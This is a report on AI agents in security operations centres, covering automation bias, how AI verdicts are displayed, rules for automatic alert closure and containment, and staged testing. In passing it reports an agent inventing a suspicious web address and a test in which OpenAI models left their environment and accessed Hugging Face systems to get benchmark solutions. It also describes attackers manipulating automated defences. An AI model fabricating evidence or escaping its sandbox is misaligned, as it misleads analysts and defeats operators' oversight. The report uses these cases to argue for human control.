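Banstola and colleagues recorded what happened to their Companion agent's verdicts on 108 real tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. The agent mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model. Six analysts used the agent, all with at least six months' experience at the SOC.

The Companion labelled 38 alerts harmless, and the study's figures imply that analysts closed all of them as harmless. Of the 40 it labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, left 12 uncertain and raised two to malicious. Of the 30 it labelled malicious, they closed seven as harmless and downgraded one to uncertain. Almost all the corrections therefore moved an alert to a less serious label.

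Many of these corrections look sensible. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed concerned the same tunnelling service, which students at the university often used on their own devices. The analysts knew that, but the agent could not look it up. Six of the seven outright disagreements were judgement calls. In the seventh, the Companion clearly made a mistake by reporting malware as if it were on the computer, when the alert's reference notes had mentioned a sample of it only as background.

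All 38 "harmless" verdicts may have been right too, but nobody investigated the tickets independently. As in the Microsoft trial, people mainly corrected the AI when it raised an alarm. A SOC that judged its reviewers by how often they overruled the AI could conclude that they were careful, even if they never questioned a "harmless" verdict.

The Companion also invented evidence in one case in the study. It named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst found this out only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but analysts sent any follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. They may have checked the others by reading the evidence, but the message logs would not record that.

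Analysts also deleted the Companion's statement of uncertainty from 26 tickets before filing them. Sometimes they had good reason to, because they had information the Companion lacked. Unless they recorded that reason, a later reader would see only a firm conclusion.

### Whether expertise protects against automation bias

Some research suggests that experts doing their own jobs are less prone to automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found the bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested people with relevant training on tasks outside their work. Where experts did realistic tasks from their own field, the evidence of bias was much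 weaker or absent. The pattern is clear enough, although the review's groups of studies with bias add up to ten, not nine.

One explanation is that crowd workers who earn more by finishing quickly have little reason to question a plausible answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

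Microsoft's trial is a warning against relying on analysts to catch an AI's wrong verdicts. Its participants were professional analysts judging real emails for money, yet seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict raised their miss rate by 29 points. However, they were not protecting their own employer and would not have to answer for a missed attack. Banstola's analysts had to put their names to their reports, which may have made them more careful.

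Time pressure is a plausible cause of automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in pathology, cites one study in which people relied more on automation when they had less time and another in which they relied on it less. Giving analysts more time for each alert may help for other reasons, but a team shouldn't expect it to solve automation bias.

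### The Dropzone test

Another randomised test produced much more favourable results, but it measured something different. In tests in July and August 2025, Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a not-for-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two simulated alerts either by hand or with Dropzone AI, a commercial investigation agent. Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, although the Alliance says Dropzone had no influence over the content.

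One alert was about access to a file store on Amazon's cloud service, and the other about failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts. Participants had to decide whether each needed further action.

| Alert | Correct with Dropzone | Correct by hand | Difference | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon file store | 97% | 68% | 29 points | 45% |
| Microsoft Entra logins | 85% | 63% | 22 points | 61% |

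The accuracy figures come from Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). They match the claim in Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) that accuracy was "22–29%" higher, if that means percentage points. In relative terms, the gains were about 43% and 35%. The Alliance's press release gives the two gains in the opposite order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* reports that people working by hand were right 86% and 81% of the time, which would make the gains only 11 and 4 points. Those figures don't fit the Alliance's headline claim, so the table's figures are more likely to be correct.

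The Alliance also scored each investigation against seven expected steps. Scores dropped by 29% between the first and second alerts for people working by hand, but by 16% for those with Dropzone. The Alliance attributes the drop to fatigue and says that AI reduced it. But everyone investigated only two alerts, and the second may have been harder to document. The Alliance also treats longer notes as a sign of more rigorous work, which is doubtful when a participant can copy wording from an AI's report.

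More importantly, a test like this can't distinguish careful review from copying. If Dropzone reached the right conclusion on both alerts, a participant who accepted its answers without checking them would have scored 100%. The Alliance's announcements give no separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong. Microsoft's agent also improved analysts' average accuracy, and the harm from wrong answers was visible only because Bono had planted mistakes.

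A team also can't rely on how sure people feel. Virtualization Review reports that both groups rated their confidence 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and takes this as a sign that AI did not create false assurance. But according to the Alliance's figures, people working by hand were wrong about a third of the time and felt just as confident as those who were nearly always right.

### Hiding the verdict until the analyst commits

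If seeing a "harmless" verdict makes analysts miss attacks, one remedy is to ask for their own decision first. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing, and according to *Trusting the Tool*, they reduce over-reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view, and that using AI to confirm their own hypothesis can lead to more accurate decisions.

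None of the SOC studies described here tested having analysts decide before they see the AI's verdict. The control group in Microsoft's trial shows how analysts perform without the verdict, but not how they respond when they see it afterwards. Some might abandon a correct decision when the AI disagrees.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), Tariq, Singh and colleagues asked 34 people to identify phishing emails with help from Llama2-7B and 24 people to identify network intrusions with help from GPT-4. None was a professional analyst, and both models are now old. Participants changed a wrong answer to match correct AI advice in 28 cases, gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in eight, and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14.

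So advice did more good than harm, and a team that never showed analysts the AI's verdict would lose that benefit. In the intrusion task, GPT-4 alone detected half the attacks and people alone detected 59%, but together they detected 75%. Everyone did the unaided part first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A sensible procedure would therefore have the analyst record a decision and a brief reason before seeing the AI's verdict. If the two disagree, she should have to name the evidence that settles whether the alert is malicious before changing her decision. In the case of the clerk's login, she could change it because the clerk confirmed the trip by phone, but not just because the AI found no mail rule. If she still thinks the alert is malicious and the AI does not, a second analyst can review it.

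Even with the label removed, analysts can work out the AI's verdict from where an alert appears if the queue lists suspected attacks first or a folder holds only alerts the AI has closed. To hide the verdict, the team has to mix suspected attacks with closed alerts and also hide any severity score or title the AI has written. Hiding the verdict slows review and causes more false alarms, so it makes most sense for alerts where a missed attack would do serious damage.

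### Showing evidence before the conclusion

Explanations don't reliably stop analysts from accepting a wrong verdict. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Explanations are therefore most useful when they make checking quicker.

Some explanations in Microsoft's trial were not specific to the email they described. When Bono attached an explanation for a harmless email to a malicious one, it was still plausible enough. In one example he prints, the agent calls an email harmless because it found no signs of phishing and the content looked like ordinary marketing, a description that would fit thousands of other emails. A reviewer can ask whether the same explanation would make sense on a different alert. If so, it provides almost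 no evidence about this one.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style.

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
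| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, with a written reason on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

In the third style, participants read, for instance, that the alert would have had a lower priority if the address were not on a list of known threats. This style made them think harder, and they reported the highest workload with it. The difference between the last two styles was not statistically significant. Participants read the written reasons fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Rajhans recommends written reasons as the main style for junior analysts, which is hard to reconcile with the novices' uncritical acceptance.

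The study is small, and Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes its guidelines as preliminary. Every participant had AI advice, so the results don't show whether any style was better than no advice. The paper also doesn't separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire on how much people trusted the system, so a high score may mean too much trust.

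Banstola and colleagues report that analysts used the Companion on just three tickets in the first month, when it described its lookups only in text. After it began attaching a screenshot of each source, use rose to nearly half of all tickets in the last four weeks. A separate program opened each source's own page to take the screenshot, so the text-only model could not have made it up. Other changes during the same period, such as analysts writing their own instructions, may also have contributed to the increase.

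A screenshot proves that a lookup happened and shows the result, but it can't reveal a search that the agent never ran. For a "harmless" verdict, the missing searches matter most. The review screen for the clerk's alert could start with a list such as this:

1. Logins by her account, past three months: 212 records, all from Britain except the latest.
2. Changes to mail settings since 3 a.m., searched under her login name: 0 records.
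3. Travel bookings: not searched.
4. Contact with the clerk by phone: none.

The AI's conclusion would appear below the searches. An analyst who knows that the mail system uses email addresses would have a fair chance of spotting the problem in the second line, but much less if the screen opened with "Harmless: consistent with holiday travel" and left the searches in an attachment. No one has tested this exact layout, but it would have analysts check each alert the way they already do when they correct an AI-written incident summary against the case file.

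### Stating error rates and confidence

Analysts need to know how often the AI is wrong to judge how far to trust it, and a single accuracy figure hides any difference in error rate between "harmless" and "malicious" verdicts. In Microsoft's trial, all the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts also received a separate figure for each type, and they still missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent called harmless. Because none of them saw the verdicts without the figures, the trial can't show whether the figures helped.

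The wording may have made things worse. "95% of 'harmless' verdicts were correct" and "the agent missed one malicious email in five" described the same results in each queue, but the first sounds like a reason to agree with the verdict and the second like a reason to check it. A review screen could give both as counts: "Of every 100 emails the AI calls harmless, about 5 are malicious. Of every 100 malicious emails, it calls about 20 harmless." The figures should come from the team's own alerts, because the first depends heavily on the share of emails that are malicious.

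The AI's stated confidence in a verdict also needs care. In the phishing task run by Tariq and colleagues, their statistical model implies that definite wording multiplied the odds of people following the advice by nearly five. A language model can write "this is clearly legitimate" as easily when its verdict is wrong as when it is right, so a team should instruct its AI to leave such phrases out.

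A numerical score is better only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts with a score of 90% turn out to be right about 90% of the time. Even then, analysts need to know what to do with it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose escalating an alert when the probability of an attack is at least

t = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

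If a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, t is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. Suppose the AI is 85% sure that the clerk's login is harmless. That leaves a 15% chance of an attack, so the analyst should escalate. A screen that displayed "15% chance of attack; escalate above 9%" would make this much clearer than "85% confident: harmless".

Chowdhury and Tanvir report that misleading confidence displays greatly increase missed attacks, but their study involved no people. They simulated analysts who escalate only when an uncalibrated score reaches 70%, and compared them with a rule that escalates at 50%. Raising the threshold can never reduce the number of missed attacks, so much of the result follows from assuming that analysts wait for 70%. Their extra safeguard, which escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, has no effect when the threshold is 9%. The threshold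 formula is still useful because using it requires a team to decide how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The answer varies by alert, so the team should set a lower threshold for the payroll clerk's account than for a test machine with no access to anything important.

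## Deciding what AI may close or change without approval

An analyst can use a threshold such as 9% to decide when to escalate an alert. The team must also decide which of the AI's decisions take effect before anyone reviews them. It should make this choice separately for closing alerts and for containment, because mistakes in each cause different kinds of damage.

Usually nobody notices when AI wrongly closes an alert. If it wrongly suspends an account, the team finds out as soon as the user calls the help desk, but the suspension can hold up the business in the meantime.

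A team can decide separately whether AI may close alerts and whether it may change systems. It might let AI end suspicious login sessions at any hour but have a person close every alert. Or it might let AI close reports of harmless newsletters, as Microsoft's phishing agent does, but not let it change any system.

### Setting the two permissions

The same five questions apply to both permissions, but the answers differ.

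| | Closing an alert | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person reverse it? | Yes, but only if something prompts her to reopen the alert while the logs still exist | Usually, for a session or an account, though not the work or payments missed meanwhile |
| How far does it reach? | One alert, or every alert linked to the same incident | One session, one account or a whole service |
| How important is the system? | A missed attack on an important system does more damage | Both an attack and a mistaken shutdown do more damage |
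| What evidence should the AI need? | Evidence of a harmless cause | Evidence of an attack, and more of it for more disruptive actions |
| How long can the decision wait? | Usually hours | Sometimes only minutes |

The two main arguments for full automation, volume and speed, support different permissions. Volume is the better reason to let AI close alerts, because there are too many for people to read. Urgency is rarely a good reason, since leaving a harmless alert open overnight makes little difference. Containment decisions are much less common, but some can't wait until a person is awake, so speed is a reason to let AI make those without approval.

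### The argument from volume

In many SOCs, nobody will assess an alert if the AI doesn't. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations leave nearly half uninvestigated. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. These figures don't show how many of the ignored alerts were real attacks.

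Suppose a month's alerts include 100 real attacks. A team of analysts that reads half the alerts and spots 80% of the attacks in that half finds 40 of them. An AI that reads every alert but spots only 60% of the attacks finds 60, although it is worse than the analysts at judging individual alerts.

This comparison assumes that the unread half of the alerts contains as many attacks as the read half, but most teams start with the alerts that look most serious. If that puts 80 of the 100 attacks in the half they read, they find 64, which is more than the AI finds. They find as many as the AI when the half they read contains 75.

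| Attacks found, of 100 | Attacks spread evenly | 80 attacks in the half the team reads |
|---|---|---|
| Team reads half | 40 | 64 |
| AI reads everything | 60 | 60 |
| Team reads half, AI reads the rest | 70 | 76 |

Sharing the work between people and AI works best in both cases. Full automation is therefore most useful for alerts that nobody would otherwise read, where even an AI that misses 40% of attacks is an improvement.

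The benefit also depends on having enough analysts to investigate what the AI escalates. If the AI escalated 2% of 1,500 unread alerts a day, analysts would have 30 more to investigate. At 15 minutes each, that would add seven and a half hours of work a day for a team that was already behind. The AI may also do worse on these alerts than it does on average, because alerts that look minor often come with little evidence.

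### The argument from speed

In the version of the clerk's case that turned out to be an attack, the intruder set up mail forwarding ten minutes after logging in. The investigator suspended the account at 9.05 a.m., almost six hours later, by which time 14 messages had left the company. An on-call analyst who approved the suspension within 15 minutes might have kept most of them from leaving, but would still have been too late to stop the intruder creating the forwarding rule.

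Attackers may also need fewer pauses in future. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete alone, based on the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports AISI's February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than that trend. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

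These results don't measure how fast an attack unfolds, because AISI counts human working time. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. But the results suggest that attackers will less often need to wait for a skilled person to work out the next step, and those waits give defenders time to respond.

*Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) cites an estimate that attackers now start exploiting a software weakness, on average, seven days before the vendor releases a fix. Prompt patching can't stop an attack that begins before the fix exists, so the SOC has to contain it. Ramsey and Chakravarty work for Google, which sells automated containment, but this argument doesn't depend on Google's product.

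Speed justifies automatic containment only when the action would stop the attacker. Ending an intruder's session achieves little if he can log back in with a clerk's password, but it helps if the next login also requires a code from the clerk's phone.

### What a person adds

An approver may have local knowledge that the AI can't look up, such as who is travelling, and may also notice that evidence is missing. *How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Nguyen, 2025) reports that Google's staff rarely review an incident without discovering a gap in their information. In Rowe's *AI in the SOC*, Dan Petrillo of BlueVoyant, which runs security operations for customers, gives the example of a firewall update that breaks the program converting the firewall's logs into searchable records. Every search for firewall activity then comes back empty, and an agent that takes this as a sign that nothing is wrong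 could close alerts wrongly for weeks.

An analyst might miss that a normally busy log has stopped arriving. A simple program that checks for each log would be more dependable, and the team could block automatic closures whenever a log they rely on stops.

Mistakes also spread further when AI makes them. If an analyst wrongly believes that a detection rule produces only false alarms, she closes the alerts on her shifts, but a colleague may disagree. An AI that makes the same mistake can close them around the clock. Language models may investigate the same alert slightly differently each time, but security teams shouldn't count on that variation to catch an attack. An attacker who discovers which activity the AI dismisses can use the same method again.

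Attackers may also exploit automatic containment. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) examines how someone could manipulate automated defences into disrupting the business they protect. For instance, an intruder who made every payroll account look stolen might get the AI to suspend them all on payday. Limiting how many accounts the AI may suspend in an hour would reduce the damage, and a person could decide whether to exceed the limit.

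Accountability is another reason to require human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), guidance from the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, holds human defenders accountable for outcomes even when AI supports their decisions. But holding an analyst accountable achieves little if they had no realistic chance to review the action. When an action takes effect automatically, the manager who approved the rule allowing it should be accountable.

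Agents can also go beyond what their operators intended. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's models, while trying to obtain the solution to a benchmark, left their test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform used by AI researchers. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the incident doesn't show how a security product behaves in ordinary use. It is still a good reason to limit an agent's access rights as well as its instructions, because an agent without permission to shut down a server can't do so even if it decides it should.

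### When approval becomes a formality

All these benefits depend on the approver having enough time and evidence to make a decision. The time is easy to calculate:

analysts needed = requests per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

Fuchs's 3,000 alerts a day come to 125 an hour. If a proper check takes five minutes, approving every AI verdict would take more than ten analysts working around the clock, but the typical team has two to ten people. If two analysts were on duty and did nothing else, each would have about 58 seconds per verdict. In that time, an analyst can read the AI's conclusion and click "approve", but can't do much to test it.

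If the team instead required approval for 20 disruptive actions a day, and each took 15 minutes to consider, approvals would take five hours a day. A small team could manage that if somebody was available when the requests arrived.

Approval also reduces the speedup from AI. Ramsey and Chakravarty claim that Google's agent cuts a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. If an analyst then spends five minutes checking the result, the total is six minutes, which is five times faster than before rather than thirty. A manager who bought the tool for the thirtyfold gain may be tempted to shorten the check.

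Attention also declines as the number of requests grows. Jackie Bow, who leads the team that builds detection tools at Anthropic, says people examine alerts less closely once they have looked at enough of them in a day. The Australian Signals Directorate lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI in cyber defence.

More time doesn't help an approver who sees too little evidence. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts could open the full evidence for every email and still missed nearly half of the attacks that the AI had called harmless. An approver who gets only "Account compromised. Suspend?" is in a worse position. A useful request for containment would show:

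- the evidence, with links to the original records
- what the action would interrupt, and for whom
- how to reverse it, and how long that takes
- what will happen if nobody answers.

The approver also needs to be able to refuse. If a tier-1 analyst has to justify every refusal to a manager but no approvals, she will probably approve most requests.

If a team has more approval requests than it can check, it can hire more people, send fewer requests, or accept that some actions are fully automatic and set limits on them. Keeping the approval button when people can't check every request is worse than any of these, because the records will make it look as if a person considered each decision.

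### Official guidance

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before high-impact actions such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. It says the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval and should never leave that choice to the agent.

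The agencies also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. This matters particularly in a SOC, where a hijacked agent could otherwise delete the evidence of what it did.

For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring approval from several agents, and for high stakes, from a person as well. However, agents built on the same model may share blind spots. In the ALERT-BENCH study, a majority vote among three investigations by GPT-4.1 missed more attacks than a single quick investigation by the same model. A team should therefore test a group of agents before treating their agreement as a safeguard.

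The joint guidance tells organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an agent that reads employees' mail logs or suspends their accounts. The Australian agency's own guide to cyber defence is more permissive. It describes AI carrying out several response procedures at once, at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions, but it says autonomous actions should be narrow, preapproved and reversible.

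The same guide also recommends human approval of "state-changing actions", which would include ending a login session. The two recommendations are compatible if a person approves small, reversible actions once, when writing the rule, and considers the others individually. According to the agency's July statement, autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance grow.

The Australian guide covers closing alerts in much less detail. In one of its scenarios, a SOC gradually comes to trust an AI to suppress false alarms, and analysts get to the important alerts faster. Nobody in the scenario checks what the AI suppressed, although elsewhere the guide recommends continuous review of AI performance. A team that followed only the rules on high-impact actions could restrict containment carefully while letting AI close thousands of alerts unchecked.

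NIST recommends keeping a list of roles that may disconnect or shut down equipment. An AI agent should also have its own entry on that list, with the actions it may take alone and the person responsible for them.

### How companies divide the work

Most published accounts come from companies that sell AI or security services, and they are clearer about containment than about closing alerts.

In January 2025, Google's detection team automated most of the evidence-gathering and left the decisions to people. Chuvakin and Nguyen report that about 97% of the team's events came from automated searches. A person then received each event with a risk score and suggestions about where to look, and decided whether to escalate it and fix the problem.

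Google has since become more ambitious about automation, at least in what it sells. TechRadar's *An AI-led defense strategy that's overseen by humans* reports that the company announced a move from human-led to AI-led defence, with people supervising. According to Ramsey and Chakravarty, Google's triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and can help close them automatically. For containment, agents gather and assess the evidence, fixed procedures carry out the response, and analysts keep control of high-impact actions. Ramsey and Chakravarty don't report how many of the agent's closures were wrong, so their post is better evidence of how much work the agent does than of how safely it can close alerts.

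Anthropic reported in May 2026 that its Claude models examine each of its own security alerts before an analyst sees it, looking up context in internal documents, messages and code. The models then label the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and add a confidence score. Anthropic says the share of alerts that turned out to be false positives fell from about one in three to 7%. This is a gain in precision, but a filter that also removed some real attacks could produce the same result.

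The company acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Its analysts review Claude's labels and track disagreements, but are still working out how often Claude misses something a person would have caught. Anthropic doesn't specify whether a "false positive" label closes an alert by itself. It promises "human control on every decision" on another page, *Defend at the pace threats now demand*. But Claude also processes thousands of minor signals in batches, so that control probably consists largely of setting limits and reviewing results afterwards.

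Microsoft's product documents give the most detail on containment, though they describe what customers can set up, not how Microsoft runs its own SOC. The automatic attack disruption feature can suspend a compromised account or cut off a suspicious device without human approval. Microsoft says the security team can undo every automatic action, so the arrangement is human-on-the-loop if someone is monitoring those actions.

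Customers can exempt particular user accounts, groups of devices or internet addresses from automated responses, but Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because exemptions weaken protection against serious attacks. For devices, customers can choose among five levels of automation, some of which require approval for certain actions. A user account, however, is either subject to automatic containment or exempt from it. A team that wants to give approval before the AI disables an executive's account would have to exempt the account and arrange the approval step separately. Without that step, the exemption could leave one of the company's most attractive targets with less protection than an ordinary employee's account.

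Petrillo recommends AI for triage, investigation and suggested responses, but wants people to decide whether a response goes ahead. He argues that the consequences of missing an attack are too serious for full autonomy to be realistic. His company, BlueVoyant, sells the services of human analysts alongside its technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

eSentire, the company whose analysts' queries to GPT-4 featured earlier, now uses Claude to imitate its best analysts' investigations. Anthropic's *eSentire scales elite cybersecurity expertise with Claude in Amazon Bedrock* claims 95% accuracy in matching them. Like any overall accuracy figure, that can't settle whether AI should close alerts alone, because it doesn't show how many attacks the system missed.

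### A rule for closing alerts

No published rule for automatic closure seems detailed enough to copy, but the evidence so far suggests what a cautious one would contain. The AI could close an alert without approval only when all of these are true:

1. The team has tested the AI on this type of alert, with this model and these instructions.
2. The AI has found evidence of a harmless cause that an attacker could not easily have faked.
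3. Every required search ran properly, and the relevant logs were arriving at the time.
4. The alert doesn't involve an account or system on the team's critical list.
5. No other open alert involves the same account or computer.

The second condition is similar to AIDA's requirement for evidence before closing an alert, but stricter. In the clerk's case, a trip her manager approved last month and a login from her company laptop might together be enough, but an emailed reply from her account or a search that found nothing would not.

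Many alerts will fail these conditions, including a large share of those nobody has time to read. The AI can still check them and escalate the suspicious ones, but the team should label the rest "checked by AI only" rather than "false positive", so that a later investigator doesn't think a person examined them.

The label also makes closed alerts easier to reopen. Chuvakin and Nguyen report that Google can automatically search past alerts and devices when it learns of a new sign of attack. If the Brazilian address turns up in a confirmed break-in next week, a SOC with that ability could reopen every alert that involved it. Wrong closures would then be less likely to stay hidden, although the search can only find attacks that resemble something the team has since learned about.

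### Three rules for a stolen account

The evidence required for containment should depend on the action. The earlier formula for deciding when to escalate an alert also works here. The loss from a mistaken action replaces the loss from a false alarm, and the net harm the action prevents in a real attack replaces the loss from a missed attack.

Suppose that ending an ordinary employee's sessions by mistake wastes £5 of her time, while ending them during a real attack prevents £1,000 of harm. Ending them is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above 5 ÷ 1,005, or about 0.5%. If shutting down a payment server by mistake costs £100,000 and shutting it down during an attack prevents a net £150,000 of harm, the threshold is 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why a single level of confidence should not trigger every kind of containment.

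A team could turn this into three rules for a suspected stolen account.

| Action | If the AI is wrong | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End an ordinary account's sessions | The user logs in again | AI, under a rule that a manager has approved | The action has already taken effect |
| Disable an executive's account | She loses access to mail and approvals, perhaps during urgent business | The duty manager, after seeing the evidence | The account stays enabled, and the request goes to a second manager |
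| Shut down a payment server | Customers can't pay | The incident lead and the person responsible for the service | The server stays on, and the AI keeps calling people |

**Ending sessions automatically.** At 3 a.m. someone logs in to the clerk's account from Brazil, where it has never been used. The AI ends all her sessions and requires a code from her phone at the next login. If the login was hers, entering the code takes her a minute. An intruder with only her password can't get back in. The AI leaves the alert open so that an analyst can check in the morning what any intruder did before losing access. Ending the sessions doesn't undo an intruder's changes, so a forwarding rule he created could keep sending out her mail.

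Even this small action needs a limit. If the AI is about to end the sessions of more than, say, 20 people in an hour, it should stop and request approval. Either a large attack is under way, or something is wrong with the AI or its data, and a person should find out which.

**Asking before disabling an executive's account.** Suppose the same alert concerns the finance director. She travels often, so an unusual country is weaker evidence than it would be for the clerk. She may also be about to approve a large payment. But an intruder could do far more harm with her account, so she should not be exempt from protection altogether.

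The AI can still end her sessions and require the code, as it would for the clerk. It then calls the duty manager to ask whether to disable the account, and shows the manager the login, any new mail rules and any payments awaiting her approval. The manager can phone her on a number the company already had on file.

The team must decide in advance what happens if the manager doesn't pick up. Leaving the account enabled gives the intruder more time. If the AI disables it after ten minutes, the rule is no longer human-in-the-loop, because silence has the same effect as approval. This may be reasonable when the evidence is strong, for example if someone has just set up forwarding of her mail to an outside address. The team should then state in the written rule that the AI may act alone after ten minutes.

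**AI alone should never shut down a payment server.** An hour later, the stolen account connects to the server that processes customers' payments. Shutting it down would stop the intruder, but also every sale. Payments already in progress might fail, and restarting the service could take much longer than stopping it.

The AI estimates a 90% chance of attack, which is above the 40% threshold, but that is not enough to let it decide on a shutdown without approval. Such emergencies are so rare that the team has almost no past cases to check whether the AI's 90% estimates are right about 90% of the time. The cost of a shutdown also changes from hour to hour, and the AI may have no information about a big sale that starts at four.

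In the meantime, the AI can block the stolen account from the server, save copies of the logs and call both decision-makers. If the payment service runs under that account, blocking the account would also interrupt payments, so the AI should ask before doing that too. The team should enforce the rule by denying the AI's account permission to shut down the server. The team also needs enough people on call that someone who can authorize a shutdown answers at four in the morning.

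## Testing the arrangement before launch and auditing it afterwards

A team can write rules for what AI may close or contain before it knows how well the AI works, but it should test the AI on the team's own alerts before any of those rules takes effect. It also has to keep testing afterwards, because the AI, the organisation and the people reviewing the AI's work all change.

### Introducing the AI in stages

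The AI should start where its mistakes do no harm and gain authority one step at a time. The sequence below is a rule of thumb, and each team has to set its own pass marks.

| Stage | What the AI does | What it must show to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Investigates old cases with known outcomes | It catches nearly all attacks of each type and cites only evidence that exists | Invented evidence, or missed attacks that the team can't explain |
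| Side by side | Investigates live alerts, but analysts don't see its verdicts | It does as well on live alerts and test attacks as it did on old cases | Searches that fail on live logs, or a lower catch rate than in the replay |
| Recommend | Gives analysts its verdict, and they decide | Analysts catch at least as many test attacks with the AI as without it | Analysts miss more attacks with the AI than without it |
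| Act on one narrow class | Closes one type of alert, or takes one type of action, without approval | It misses no test attacks of that type, and sampled decisions hold up | Any missed attack, or an untested change to the model or logs |
| Widen | Takes on one more type at a time | The same evidence for each new type | The same failures, for the type affected |

**Replay.** The AI should have the same information an analyst had at the time. The team must remove the final label and closing notes, which would make the test too easy. Newer information can also make it too easy. If the Brazilian address in the payroll clerk's case has since appeared on a public list of malicious addresses, an AI that looks it up today has a clue the analyst lacked. The test is unfairly hard if the SIEM has deleted the old logs, because the AI's searches will return nothing even though the evidence existed on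 the night.

The recorded outcomes may also be wrong. The interns in Kersten's study typically took only four actions before deciding, so a "harmless" label may be based on very little investigation. When the AI's answer differs from an old label, a senior analyst should reinvestigate the case before counting it as an AI error.

The replay also needs enough real attacks. If the AI catches all of them, a rough upper limit for its true miss rate is 3 divided by the number of attacks. Catching 60 out of 60 suggests that the AI misses no more than about 5% of such attacks. If it catches 10 out of 10, its true miss rate could still be about a quarter. Most small SOCs don't have 60 well-documented attacks on file, so they will have to add simulated ones.

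While the AI and analysts assess the same alerts side by side, the analysts shouldn't see the AI's verdicts, because these would influence their decisions and spoil the comparison. A senior analyst investigates the alerts where the AI and analysts disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, since both may have missed the same attack.

Before launch, the team should also record how long analysts take without AI and how many test attacks they catch. It will need both figures to judge whether the AI helps, and this is the last chance to collect them.

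The recommend stage tests how well the analyst and the AI perform together. An accurate AI can still fail at this stage if automation bias makes analysts miss more attacks. The team can then go back a stage, or try having analysts record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation.

Automated action is best limited to one narrow class of alerts. A suitable class might be logins from an unusual country when the company has booked the employee's trip there and she is using her work laptop. "Login alerts" would be far too broad.

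Aaron Bugal, a field security chief at the security company Sophos, considers the first 90 to 180 days especially important for reviewing an autonomous system's decisions, according to PCQuest. The team should check completed investigations to see whether the AI classified each alert correctly and acted appropriately. Sophos sells this kind of service and closes more than half of its own cases autonomously, so Bugal has relevant experience but also an interest in customers accepting automation. PCQuest gives no data to support the 90-to-180-day period.

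The number of cases is a better basis for deciding how long a review should run than the number of days. A class with ten alerts a day produces 900 in 90 days, while one with two alerts a week produces about 26. The dates also matter, because a review that ends in November won't cover the Christmas holidays, when many employees log in from unusual places.

The team should extend automation one type of alert at a time and put each new type through the earlier stages, because success with one type is little evidence of success with the next. This is slower than automating a whole category at once, but when something goes wrong, the team has to withdraw permission for only one type.

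### A replay of ten tickets

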